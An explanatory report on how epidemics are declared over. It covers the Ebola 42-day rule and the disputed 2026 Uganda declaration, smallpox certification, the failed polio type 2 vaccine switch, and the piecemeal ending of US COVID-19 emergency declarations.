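Declaring an outbreak over too early does a lot of harm if health workers leave that day, but much less if they stay and keep testing. The 90 days of surveillance after an Ebola declaration are therefore a reason to accept a shorter wait before the declaration.

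### Is 42 days too long or too short?

Epidemiologists now use data from a particular outbreak to estimate its end-of-outbreak probability, the chance that no further cases will occur. An early effort concerned polio, which is hard to rule out because most infected people never become paralysed and so never come to a doctor's attention. As Djaafara and colleagues describe, Eichner and Dietz simulated the random course of infections in *Eradication of poliomyelitis* (1996) to find how long a population must go without a case before the virus can be declared extinct with a chosen probability of error. The wait has to be long because so few infections are detected. The WHO required two years without a case even for smallpox, which produced a visible rash.

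Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the 42-day wait for Ebola. Djaafara and colleagues simulated outbreaks with the characteristics of the West African epidemic of 2013–2016. They added cases that surveillance might have missed around the time of the last patient's illness, and projected each outbreak forward for 300 days. In most scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over after 42 days was below 46 per cent, so they concluded that the wait was too short.

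In *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024) studied two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of eight cases in the Likati health zone in 2017 and one of 130 cases in Équateur province in 2020. When the authorities declared them over under the 42-day rule, the estimated risk of another case was 0.12 per cent in Likati and 0.01 per cent in Équateur. A government willing to accept a 1 per cent risk could have declared the Likati outbreak over 12 days sooner and the Équateur outbreak 23 days sooner.

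Their calculation builds on a formula from Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, which applies when investigators know who infected whom. Each past patient contributes one factor, the chance that this person will cause no further cases, and the end-of-outbreak probability is the product of all of them:

[1 − q(1 − F)]^(k + a)

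F is the share of a patient's secondary cases expected to have appeared by now, and a is the number that have appeared. R is the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. A low k means strong superspreading, in which a few patients infect many people and most infect nobody. The term q equals R/(R + k). As time passes, F approaches 1, and so does the whole factor. A patient who has already infected many people keeps the probability low for longer, because that patient is more likely to infect others.

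When investigators don't know who infected whom, Hart and colleagues average over the possible chains of infection, giving more weight to the likelier ones. For Likati, where they could compare this method with one that uses the known chains, the two gave declaration dates at most two days apart. They infer that full contact tracing may be unnecessary if its only purpose is to time the announcement. But their method assumes that health workers have found every case, and contact tracing is one of the main ways they find them.

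Much of the gap between a confidence below 46 per cent and one above 99 per cent seems to come from what each team counted. Djaafara and colleagues started their projections at the last patient's recovery or death and counted how many had cases after day 42. As they describe it, they kept projections in which new cases had already appeared on, say, day 20. In a real outbreak, health workers would probably have detected some of those cases and restarted the count, so nobody would have been considering a declaration on day 42. Hart's team instead asked how likely another case was given that none had appeared.

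The two calculations can give very different answers. In one simulated scenario, each patient infected 0.6 people on average, there was no superspreading, and all earlier patients were in perfect isolation. Reaching 95 per cent confidence that the outbreak was over took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms. With the same figures and surveillance that misses nothing, about a month of actually observing no new cases would be enough. The gap narrows as surveillance gets worse, because an absence of reported cases is then weaker evidence that the outbreak is over.

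The studies also make different assumptions. Hart's team assumed strong superspreading, meaning that most patients infect nobody and an outbreak dies out easily. Djaafara's team included scenarios without superspreading and allowed for missed cases, which Hart's team did not. Together, the studies suggest that 42 days is more than enough for a small, well-traced outbreak but not very reliable for a badly monitored one.

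An outbreak can continue even when the estimated probability that it has ended is high. On 17 April 2017 the Likati data contained a single patient, who had fallen ill 21 days earlier. Using the exact formula, Bradbury and colleagues put the probability that the outbreak was over at 96 per cent. Seven more people then fell ill. This doesn't refute the method, since events with a 4 per cent chance sometimes happen. But a government that declared outbreaks over at 95 per cent would have declared this one over too early, and the 42-day rule would have prevented that.

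Djaafara's team proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's first symptoms, then a final declaration after 90 more days of enhanced surveillance. The 63 days would lengthen the present wait only modestly. Survivors in West Africa took about 15 days on average to recover, so the present rule already runs to about day 57 after the first symptoms. Fatal cases last about eight days, so the count can end around day 50 if the last patient dies. The proposal would mainly stop a quick death from shortening the wait. The team estimates that, in most scenarios, it would take the further 90 days to be more than 95 per cent confident that the outbreak is over.

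### Cases that nobody reported

Two studies from 2025 looked at missed cases in the same outbreak, which infected 54 people in Équateur province in 2018. A response team arrived on 8 May and left on 24 July, when the authorities declared the outbreak over. Both groups of researchers cautiously assumed that the virus would spread as fast after the team left as it had before the team came, when each patient was infecting between two and three others.

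In *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak*, Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues (2025) calculated the risk of further cases at the start of each week. Assuming health workers had found every case, the risk fell below 5 per cent on 23 July, a day before the team left. If they had found 80 per cent of cases, the date moved to 6 August, and if they had found only half, it moved to 27 August, five weeks later than if they had found them all.

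Plank and colleagues got dates between 22 and 30 July and said the reporting rate had relatively little effect on the timing. The two results are closer than they look, because Plank's team tried only reporting rates of 80 to 100 per cent for Ebola, and the weekly checks in the other study could delay a date by several days. Plank's team also tested a rate as low as 40 per cent for New Zealand's COVID-19 outbreak of 2020, and this delayed the end by only five days compared with full reporting. But COVID-19 passes from one person to the next in about five days, compared with 15 for Ebola, so a missed chain of infection becomes apparent sooner.

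Ogi-Gittins and colleagues also considered what happens when officials are unsure how many cases they are missing. At a 5 per cent threshold, using a range of reporting rates gave the same date as using the average, 75 per cent. At a 1 per cent threshold, the range delayed the date by a week, from 27 August to 3 September. As in the simpler calculation above, doubt about the quality of surveillance matters most when officials want to be very sure.

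Plank and colleagues also show that the answer depends on what "over" means. It can mean that nobody else will be infected, that nobody else will be infected or reported as a case, or that no remaining chain of infection will grow into a large outbreak. The last is the easiest to satisfy because it allows a few more people to fall ill. In their examples, strong superspreading made the estimated end one to two weeks earlier, because most chains then die out on their own. But a chain that survives can grow very quickly, so they suggest that officials may want a stricter threshold.

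Under the stopping rule, the acceptable risk equals the loss from waiting another period, divided by d times the loss from a false all-clear. Both losses are judgements about how much harm people should bear, so epidemiologists cannot say whether 5 per cent or 1 per cent is the right threshold.

### Liberia, 2015–16

The WHO applied the 42-day rule in West Africa. According to Djaafara and colleagues, Liberia's outbreak was declared over three times before it actually ended.

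Flare-ups in the region came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after declarations. Since each declaration followed a 42-day wait, the flare-ups came 93 to 122 days after the last known patient had recovered or been buried, which is more than four times the longest incubation period. The better explanation for at least some of them is that the virus had persisted in survivors, who can pass it on sexually months after they recover, although a hidden chain of infection through several people could also last that long.

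The 42-day rule can't detect a survivor who carries the virus but hasn't yet infected anybody, because that survivor produces no cases. For this route, d is close to zero until the day of the flare-up. Even doubling the wait to 84 days would have caught none of the four flare-ups. The 90 days of enhanced surveillance covered all of them without keeping the country under an outbreak declaration for another three months.

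The estimates above of the probability that an outbreak has ended all leave out transmission from survivors. That is a serious omission after an epidemic with thousands of survivors, and a figure such as 0.01 per cent applies only to the routes of infection in the model. The 42-day rule has the same limitation. Forty-two days without a new case are good evidence that recent chains of infection have stopped, but telling Liberians that their country was "Ebola free" implied more than that.

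### Uganda, 2026

Uganda's outbreak looked much easier to declare over. It began on 15 May 2026 as an offshoot of the Congolese epidemic, which is still a PHEIC. Uganda had 20 confirmed patients, two of whom died. Fifteen had caught the virus in Congo and five in Uganda. Health workers followed up all 836 known contacts, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026).

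The last Ugandan patient left hospital on 16 June. Within a week, laboratory tests confirmed a twentieth case, in a traveller from Congo. An official interviewed in *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (Agaba, 2026) said the traveller had crossed the border hidden in cargo. The patient recovered and went home on 16 July. That day, the health minister, Chris Baryomunsi, said the country must stay vigilant through the WHO's 42-day countdown, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Discharges Last Ebola Patient, Begins 42-Day Countdown to End Outbreak* (2026). The WHO warned that another imported case would restart the countdown.

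Uganda's Ministry of Health (2026) declared the country free of Ebola on 28 July, saying that it had completed the mandatory 42 days since the discharge of "the last Ugandan national" on 16 June. The WHO counted the 42 days from the discharge of a patient with an imported case on 16 July, which put the end at 27 August.

The ministry's choice of starting date is hard to defend. A virus spreads from a foreign patient as easily as from a citizen, and the ministry said that the five Ugandans had caught it while caring for imported cases. It also said that it had detected no new cases during the 42 days, but the twentieth patient, whom it included in its total, had tested positive during that period.

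The ministry also made a second, much better argument in its statement. Investigators knew where the virus had come from, had linked every confirmed case to another, and had quarantined all identified contacts for 21 days. The ministry accepted the 42-day rule where transmission is uncertain, but argued that a fixed interval need not be the only test when investigators have completely reconstructed an outbreak. The researchers who calculate end-of-outbreak probabilities hold a similar position, and their results for small, well-traced outbreaks support the ministry's argument.

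The risk of further cases on 28 July was probably low. Anyone the last patient had infected before the positive test would have fallen ill by about 12 July. Health workers who treated the patient could in principle have caught the virus as late as 16 July, when the patient was already testing negative, and fallen ill as late as 6 August. The larger doubt concerned the journey, because someone who travels hidden in cargo may have met people unknown to contact tracers. The ministry published no estimate of the risk and had set no criterion in advance that others could use to check its conclusion.

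The difference between the two counts was easy to miss. Muhumuza (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Uganda declares itself Ebola-free as Congo continues to struggle with the outbreak*, that the last patient left hospital on 16 June and that the authorities had waited the recommended 42 days. Xinhua's *Uganda declares end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) gave the July discharge and noted that the WHO's countdown was incomplete.

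WHO officials avoided a public quarrel, but they sent no congratulations in July (Musoke, *Uganda Finally Gets Ebola Clearance From Who*, 2026). On 4 August the agency's regional director, Mohamed Janabi, told journalists in Uganda that people should judge the country by how well it had responded, not by procedural timelines (allAfrica, *WHO Defends Uganda's Early Declaration of End to Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). The WHO nevertheless kept to its own count. On 27 August it declared the outbreak over together with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, this time with congratulations, and Baryomunsi received a certificate.

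No new case appeared between the two dates, so the ministry was correct that the outbreak had ended. This is only weak evidence for its counting method, because when an outbreak has probably ended, new cases usually won't appear whichever method is used.

The ministry had reasons to hurry. Uganda had partly closed its border with Congo, shut nearby markets and postponed a pilgrimage that officials expected to draw more than a million Congolese visitors. The July statement assured investors and tourists that the country was open for business. Some officials had questioned whether to declare an outbreak at all, because of the harm to the economy. The stopping rule takes these economic costs into account, but they also make it useful to have an outside certifier with a fixed rule, because a government that loses money with every extra day is badly placed to judge whether another one is necessary.

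The early announcement did not persuade the United States, which still had travel restrictions on Uganda in early August. Jean Kaseya, the head of the African agency, accused the country of double standards because France had also had an imported case and faced no similar measures. Even the August declaration covered only the infections that Uganda already knew about. The border with Congo was still busy, and the WHO warned on the day of the declaration that a traveller could bring the virus back.

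## How was the world convinced that smallpox was gone?

In the 1970s the WHO set out to show that smallpox had disappeared from the whole world, whereas Uganda's declaration of July 2026 concerned 20 patients in one country. The WHO had been running an intensified campaign against smallpox since 1967. If the campaign succeeded, every country could give up routine vaccination and travellers' vaccination certificates, both of which were expensive. Ending vaccination would also save lives, because the vaccine occasionally killed people. But governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed that smallpox was gone, and many health officials had doubted throughout the campaign that anyone could eradicate it.

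The fullest account of how the WHO convinced the world is *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. Its authors include Frank Fenner, who chaired the commission that certified that smallpox was gone, and Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, who led the WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit in turn. They had an obvious interest in telling a success story, but they also record many of the programme's mistakes.

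### Why it was possible to rule smallpox out

Smallpox infected only people, so it could not survive in animals and return. Infection without symptoms was rare, and people who had it did not pass the virus on. The virus also did not lie dormant and reactivate years later. Any continuing chain of infection would therefore produce visibly sick people. This allowed a WHO expert committee in 1971 to define eradication as the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola, the smallpox virus, and to look only for that illness.

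Few diseases meet these conditions. In 1915 the Rockefeller Foundation's health commission chose yellow fever for worldwide eradication, but the goal proved unworkable in the 1930s, when scientists realised that animals carried the virus. Tuberculosis can stay hidden in a healthy person for decades.

The committee's definition of eradication did not cover virus in laboratory freezers. Some experts wanted it to require destroying every stock, but nobody could have checked every freezer in the world.

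### How the WHO gathered the evidence

Certification began with a report by each country's own health authorities, often with help from WHO staff. Earlier campaigns against malaria and the yellow fever mosquito had taught the WHO that a visiting team must rely on national records and test how good they are, because it can't establish by itself that a country is free of a disease. The reports therefore described how many health posts a country had, how regularly they reported, and what special searches had found.

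Search teams asked in schools, markets and health posts about smallpox, and usually tried to cover a fifth to a quarter of the population. In the last countries to eliminate the disease, they went from house to house. Each month, separate assessors revisited up to a tenth of the places searched, chosen at random, to check the teams' work.

Teams also checked children's faces for scars. Variola major, the severe form of smallpox, left permanent scars on about 70 per cent of survivors in Asia, so the age of the youngest scarred child showed roughly when the disease had last been present. Some older children should have had scars from the years when smallpox was common, so a team that found none had probably not looked properly.

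In India in 1977, national teams examined 271,897 preschool children and found no pockmarks, according to *Smallpox*, a review from 2021. They found pockmarks on 38 of 224,297 schoolchildren. An international commission found them on 18 of 26,665 schoolchildren, about four times the rate. The national teams may have missed some, but commissions also deliberately visited high-risk areas, which could explain the difference. The most important result was that the commission also found no pockmarks on preschool children.

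Variola minor, a milder form of smallpox, rarely left scars. In Somalia only 7 per cent of patients had five or more facial pockmarks a year after recovery. Where this form had been common, health workers searched for chickenpox instead of scars, because doctors sometimes confused the two diseases and because a system that found most chickenpox cases would probably have found smallpox too. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested more than 4,000 specimens a year in 1978 and 1979 and found no variola virus in any collected after October 1977.

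In 1974 India introduced rumour registers, which listed every suspected case of smallpox and, later, every case of fever with a rash. Qualified staff investigated each one. Rewards for reporting a case began in Indonesia, where local officials had hidden cases for fear of punishment. Health officers in India also had a reason to hide smallpox, because reporting it risked a transfer for failing to vaccinate properly, but junior staff who wanted the reward would bypass them and report it. Supervisors also asked villagers whether they knew about the reward, to check whether searchers had really visited. In 1978 the WHO offered its own reward of US$1,000 for a confirmed case anywhere in the world, which nobody ever collected.

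### Independence from the country and from the WHO

When a country was ready, an international commission of experts came to test its report. The members had one to three weeks for travel and could choose which villages to visit. They could examine only a tiny part of the population, so they judged whether the health services would have detected smallpox if it had spread in the previous two years. They could conclude that they were satisfied, or that they would be once the country took specific further measures.

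The first commission, for South America in 1973, was not very independent. Brazil had reported the continent's last case, and its government insisted that its own Secretary of Public Health, Alfredo Bica, be chairman. Several members had worked on the eradication campaign. The commission examined the records in what *Smallpox and Its Eradication* calls a "rather cursory and superficial manner". It correctly concluded that smallpox was gone, but recommended that routine vaccination continue, which defeated the purpose of certification.

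In 1974, the WHO asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission for Indonesia, because both were among the countries most at risk if smallpox was still there. One of these members had heard recent rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought smallpox was almost certainly present in the slums of Jakarta. WHO staff welcomed their scepticism, since doubters who changed their minds would be more convincing to everyone else. Later commissions rarely included officials of the country under review.

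The WHO's staff also had a stake in the result, having spent years on the campaign. If they had both chosen and judged the evidence, other scientists would have had reason to question even an honest verdict. In 1978 the Director-General therefore appointed a Global Commission of scientists and health administrators to advise on what evidence was needed and decide whether the whole world was free of smallpox.

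The commission was not fully separate from the WHO's smallpox unit. The WHO chose the members, who included Henderson, the unit's former head. Arita, his successor, served as the commission's secretary, and the unit drafted its final report. Governments could also present their evidence selectively. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, a study of smallpox eradication in Bhutan, argues that a vague account of past outbreaks there was meant to reassure the visiting commission despite data of uneven quality. But the WHO publicly encouraged anyone with doubts to raise them well before the final verdict, and 76 experts from 48 countries had seen the evidence firsthand as members of the visiting commissions.

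The Global Commission required more evidence where the risk was higher. For 121 countries and territories, including Iceland, it accepted a signed statement that there had been no smallpox for at least two years. International commissions certified 63 of the other 79, and the Global Commission judged the remaining 16 from expert visits or detailed reports. On 9 December 1979 its members signed their conclusion that smallpox had been eradicated. The World Health Assembly, with delegates from all 155 member states, unanimously accepted it on 8 May 1980.

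### Why two years?

In 1962 the WHO's Director-General proposed waiting for three years without a case before declaring smallpox gone, probably following the rule for malaria. In 1967 a scientific group settled on two years "without much discussion", and the official history calls the choice arbitrary.

Later experience gave the two-year rule some support. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks between 10 and 34 weeks after they thought they had stopped transmission, well within the required 104 weeks. After eradication in the Indian subcontinent, the Smallpox Eradication unit believed that one year would be enough where intensive searches continued, but it kept to two years to be safe.

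*Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, another chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, describes a harder case, Malawi. The country reported its last patient in December 1969. In April 1972 Ziaul Islam, a WHO epidemiologist, found 48 people in a remote southern area who had caught smallpox after that, the last of them in February 1971. The disease had continued for 14 months after the last reported case, and the programme took another 14 months to find out. A commission visiting exactly two years after the last report would not have known about the outbreak, but it would still have been right to say that smallpox had gone, because the outbreak had died out on its own.

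A later survey in the same area found a pockmarked girl and two other possible cases, said to date from September 1972. Investigators never established what had happened, but they decided that the villagers' dates were unreliable and that the last real case was in 1971. They may well have been right, but the programme had relied on villagers' memories to date scars elsewhere, so leaving the question open would have been more consistent. The uncertainty did not affect the verdict, because the commission reached Malawi in March 1978, more than five years after the latest of these dates.

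A longer wait could also make up for weaker surveillance. Fifteen West African countries had largely stopped looking for smallpox by the time a commission came in 1976, but six years had passed since the region's last known case. To survive that long, the virus would have had to infect many hundreds of people. Health services had noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever within a year, so they would probably have noticed those smallpox cases too.

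### War in the Horn of Africa and late evidence from China

The last person known to have caught smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, who developed a rash in Merca, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. To confirm that he was the last, smallpox workers had to search Somalia and its neighbours during a war. *The Completion of Global Certification*, also in *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, describes how Somali forces occupied Ethiopia's Ogaden desert in July 1977 and Ethiopian troops retook the main towns the following March. Workers searched from both sides as the front moved. The region's smallpox was variola minor, which left few survivors with scars that searchers could look for.

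Between November 1978 and April 1979, Ethiopian teams visited 20,322 of the country's 20,828 farmers' associations, through which they could reach about two-thirds of the population. They also returned to the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 of the 99 districts where smallpox had occurred since 1971. War and resettlement kept the teams out of the other 35 districts, most of them in Eritrea and the Ogaden. The teams found two unrecorded outbreaks, both from before the country's last known case in August 1976. Laboratories tested 6,671 specimens from Ethiopia, Somalia, Kenya and Djibouti in 1978 and 1979, and all were negative.

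The WHO had chosen 26 October 1979, exactly two years after Maalin's rash appeared, as the target date for certifying the region, and had arranged for the world's media to cover it. The four commissions finished their visits that month and met the date. Postponing would have been embarrassing, so the publicity plan put the commissions under the kind of pressure that using independent assessors was supposed to prevent. There is no sign that this pressure led them to overlook a case.

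China had no working relationship with the WHO until 1972, and its officials said they had eliminated smallpox long ago and saw no need for inspectors. In 1978 they refused a visit and declined to nominate a member of the Global Commission. Their report that November was two pages long. After informal diplomacy, they admitted Fenner and Joel Breman, a WHO epidemiologist, in July 1979. The two men visited Beijing, Shanghai and the province of Yunnan, where a survey found no pockmarked person under 20. They could not go to Tibet, and the evidence from there did not arrive until November.

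In August, Arita asked the Global Commission's members whether they would certify China as free of smallpox immediately. Eight said yes, five wanted to discuss it in December, and six did not reply. The Commission certified China on 9 December, the same day its members signed the declaration that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide.

The Chinese evidence was incomplete. In the 1980s the WHO learned of outbreaks in northern China between 1962 and 1965, with just over 300 cases. The Commission had believed that the country's last local outbreak was in 1961. Traditional healers had caused the later outbreaks by variolation, an old practice of infecting people with smallpox material to give them a mild case and later immunity. Parents turned to these healers when vaccine ran short in the early 1960s. The healers had kept the virus in sealed jars with honey and maintained it by inoculating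 their own children every year.

The Commission had therefore certified China without knowing about its last outbreaks. The certification stood because those outbreaks had ended 14 years earlier, much longer ago than the rule required.

### The virus in the laboratory

In August and September 1978, ten months after Maalin fell ill, a university laboratory experimenting with the virus caused a smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England. The cases were the last known in the world, but they did not restart the two-year count. The definition of eradication excluded well-contained importations, and the Global Commission treated an escape from a laboratory the same way. This was reasonable because the Commission was asking whether smallpox was still spreading naturally, but the outbreak showed that people could catch the disease even after natural transmission had stopped.

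It gave laboratories a strong reason to surrender their stocks. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, reports that the number holding the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to seven in December 1979 and four by the end of 1981. Since 1984 only two have officially held it, one in the United States and one in Russia, and WHO safety experts inspect them every two years. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) records that the organization set up a committee in 1990 that was ultimately to oversee the destruction of these last stocks. The 2021 review still listed both laboratories.

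### What stayed in place after 1980

The Global Commission made 19 recommendations when it concluded that smallpox was gone. It advised countries to stop vaccinating everyone except researchers at special risk. It advised the WHO to keep enough vaccine for 200 million people, continue investigating reports of smallpox, and watch for monkeypox, a related disease now called mpox, in West and Central Africa.

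Between 1980 and 1986, WHO headquarters received 131 reports of suspected smallpox, all of them false alarms. Chickenpox accounted for 54 and mistakes by news media for 42. Some health officials who still doubted that smallpox had been eradicated had wanted to start vaccinating whenever a suspected case was reported, so the WHO advised governments to wait until an experienced doctor and a laboratory supported the diagnosis. Without this system, a single rumour might have revived mass vaccination in one place and weakened confidence in eradication elsewhere.

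The best evidence that governments believed the declaration is that most of them stopped vaccinating the public. The number of countries still doing so fell from 103 at the end of 1979 to 52 a year later and seven by the end of 1981. Several armies continued vaccinating for longer. The official history attributes this to politics, and the remaining stocks of the virus offer an obvious motive, since they could worry military planners who accepted that the disease was gone.

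### Polio type 2: a correct certificate and a failed withdrawal

Polio is much harder to rule out than smallpox because most infections cause no symptoms. Type 2, one of three types of the virus, paralyses about one in 2,000 people it infects, and type 1 about one in 200. If 2,000 people caught type 2, there would be a 37 per cent chance that nobody became paralysed. With type 1, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. A type 2 outbreak can therefore infect thousands of people before a doctor sees the first patient, which is why health workers also test sewage for the virus.

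*National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann et al., 2017) explains that separate national, regional and global commissions examine the evidence for polio eradication. The global commission certified the eradication of wild poliovirus type 2 in 2015, 16 years after it was last detected. It certified the eradication of type 3, last detected in 2012, in 2019. Wild type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

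The certificates cover only wild poliovirus. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which in rare cases regains the ability to spread and paralyse, usually where few children are immune. The smallpox vaccine did not carry this risk because it used vaccinia, a different virus that does not turn into smallpox. Once wild type 2 had disappeared, every case of type 2 polio came from the vaccine. Type 2 also accounted for more than 90 per cent of cases in outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus, according to *OPV Cessation*, a statement by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign.

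The programme therefore planned to remove type 2 from the oral vaccine everywhere at once. WHO (2015) listed the conditions, which included verified eradication of wild type 2 and at least six months without a persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to a vaccine containing only types 1 and 3. They were also supposed to give children at least one dose of an injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and protects against paralysis from all three types. Roland Sutter, then at the WHO, later reported the result in *Study shows "the switch" was a success*.

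For two years the results looked good, with vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus in only four countries. Then outbreaks in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo spread to their neighbours, and cases rose from 84 in the third year after the switch to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. GPEI commissioned an evaluation from two polio specialists, Molodecky and Sutter. Their report, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024), concluded that "the switch was a failure". In eight years, vaccine-derived type 2 had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, about ten times as many as in the six years before, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. The verdict is more credible because Sutter was contradicting his own published judgement.

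Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame emergency vaccination campaigns that were too late, too small or poorly carried out, and leaders who did not recognise how serious the problem had become. The campaigns also had to use live type 2 vaccine, which could start new outbreaks while ending old ones. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 new strains found since the switch came from vaccine used inside the country.

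Some of the problems already existed in April 2016, when vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus was circulating undetected in some places and too few children in high-risk areas were immune. Countries were also supposed to collect and destroy all the old vaccine, but most checked fewer than 30 per cent of their local health facilities. A draft annex to the evaluation (GPEI, 2024) described leftover vaccine as key to the overall failure. The final report, which was more cautious, found that leftover vials had probably caused few outbreaks, although one that may have started this way in Pakistan in 2019 led to more than 500 cases there and in Afghanistan.

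The 2015 certificate was correct, because wild type 2 has not come back. The mistake was judging that vaccine-derived type 2 was controlled well enough for countries to stop using the vaccine. That judgement was based on weaker evidence and affected children more directly, since vaccine-derived virus can cause the same paralysis as wild virus.

GPEI accepted that the evaluation had found shortcomings, but maintained that the decision was based on the best evidence available at the time. It also pointed out that cases had fallen by about 60 per cent between 2020 and 2023, helped by a new oral vaccine that is less likely to start outbreaks.

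GPEI still intends to withdraw the remaining oral vaccine after it has eradicated wild type 1. Molodecky and Sutter want GPEI to eliminate every persistent vaccine-derived outbreak before the withdrawal, and to define success and failure in advance. They also propose making a final judgement two years after the withdrawal. That seems too early on their own evidence, because the steep rise after the 2016 switch began only in the fourth year. Reviewers in 2018 could easily have called the switch a success, unless their criteria counted the ongoing outbreaks in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a failure.

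## What did the United States end when it ended its COVID-19 emergency in 2023?

Officials and legislators ended the legal powers of the American COVID-19 emergency piece by piece, because the government had declared the emergency under several laws. Some of those declarations ended in the spring of 2023, and others are still in force in December 2026. Nobody certified the end of the emergency the way Fenner's commission certified the end of smallpox. No panel set criteria in advance, and no outside experts tested the evidence.

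### Five kinds of declaration

Health secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020 under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. On 13 March, President Trump declared a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Disaster declarations under the Stafford Act, which allow the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for relief, began the same day and came to cover every state. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023) stresses that these three types of declaration are independent. The health secretary also made two kinds of declaration about medical products. One lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise products that it has not fully approved, and the other protects those who make or administer such products from lawsuits.

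| Declaration | Who could end it | If nobody acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency (National Emergencies Act) | The president, or Congress by a joint resolution, subject to veto | It lapsed on its anniversary, 1 March | Ended 10 April 2023 |
| Public health emergency (section 319) | The health secretary, or Congress by a new law | It lapsed after 90 days | Lapsed 11 May 2023 |
| Disaster declarations (Stafford Act) | FEMA, by closing the "incident period" | They stayed open | Closed 11 May 2023 |
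| Emergency use of medical products (section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | The health secretary | They stayed in force | Due to end 26 December 2026 for devices, 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products |
| Protection from lawsuits (PREP Act) | The health secretary | It lapses on a date the secretary has set | In force until 31 December 2029 |

Officials renewed the public health emergency 13 times, and President Biden continued the national emergency three times. In theory, an emergency that lapses unless renewed makes officials regularly reconsider it, but yearly renewal does not seem to do much to stop national emergencies from continuing. Lauren Boebert, a Republican from Colorado, told the House of Representatives in 2023 that more than 35 were still in effect.

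Xavier Becerra, Biden's health secretary, renewed the public health emergency for the last time partly so that it would end on a convenient date. It was already due to run until 11 April 2023, but he renewed it on 9 February, two months early, so that the new 90 days would run out on 11 May. NAFSA, an association of international educators, reproduces the text, in which Becerra cited the pandemic's continued consequences and the need for "an organized and coordinated transition" out of the emergency.

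### The quarrel over timing

In September 2022 Biden said in a television interview that "the pandemic is over". The remark had no legal effect, though he could have ended the national emergency that day by signing a proclamation. Becerra then renewed the public health emergency three more times. The Congressional Record's *Relating to a National Emergency Declared by the President on March 13* (2023) shows that Republicans quoted the remark repeatedly when the House debated the national emergency on 1 February 2023. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who led the opposition, replied that nearly 4,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 the week before.

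Two days earlier, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023), the White House had announced that it would end both emergencies on 11 May and had opposed two House bills that would end them at once. It warned that an abrupt end would create "wide-ranging chaos and uncertainty throughout the health care system". States could lose billions of dollars for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and tens of millions of people could lose their cover. Hospitals would have no time to retrain staff or change their billing, and patients who saw doctors by video would suddenly lose access to them. At the Mexican border, officials would have to stop expelling migrants before they had other policies ready.

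Almost all of these dangers came from ending the public health emergency, the subject of one bill, H.R. 382. The other, H.J.Res. 7, concerned only the national emergency. By opposing both in one statement, the White House made ending the national emergency sound more dangerous than its own reasons supported. The confusion persisted in March, when The Washington Times (2023) wrote that the "chaos" warning was about the national emergency.

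Supporters of H.J.Res. 7 argued that the emergency powers were no longer justified. Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who opened the debate, said that Congress had meant the National Emergencies Act for extraordinary situations in which a president must act quickly. In March 2020 the virus was new and little understood, but three years later there were treatments and better ways to track it. He added that the national emergency would lapse on 1 March if Biden did nothing, so Biden would have to extend it to keep it in place until May. Thomas Massie of Kentucky noted that the White House had promised 60 days' notice and was taking about 100.

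Paul Gosar of Arizona, who had introduced the resolution, complained that the House had not voted on the emergency in nearly three years, although the Act requires Congress to review an emergency every six months. His complaint would hold regardless of the death toll, because emergency powers let a president act before Congress can, and by 2023 Congress had had plenty of time to act.

Other supporters blamed the declaration for business closures, vaccine mandates and broken supply chains. These arguments were weaker. The White House said neither emergency restricted individual conduct, and Larsen said there was no record of the declaration harming supply chains.

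Larsen's better argument was that Congress and federal agencies had tied many provisions to the national emergency, and the resolution would end them all at once without anyone having examined each one. He listed extra time for laid-off workers to keep their employer's health insurance, home confinement for prisoners at high risk from the disease, court hearings by video, and sickness and unemployment benefits for rail workers. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned that it could be difficult to work out how ending the public health emergency would affect any particular programme.

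Larsen also wanted time for "a careful review on science" before the emergency ended, but the White House plan did not promise one. In its statement, the White House gave no level of deaths or hospital admissions at which the emergency should end, and it justified the 11 May date by the need to give notice and wind programmes down in an orderly way.

### A one-sentence law

The House passed H.J.Res. 7 that day by 229 votes to 197. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, February 1st, 2023* (2023), 218 Republicans and 11 Democrats voted for it, and only Democrats voted against it. Donald Payne, a New Jersey Democrat, had told the chamber that the bill was "not going anywhere".

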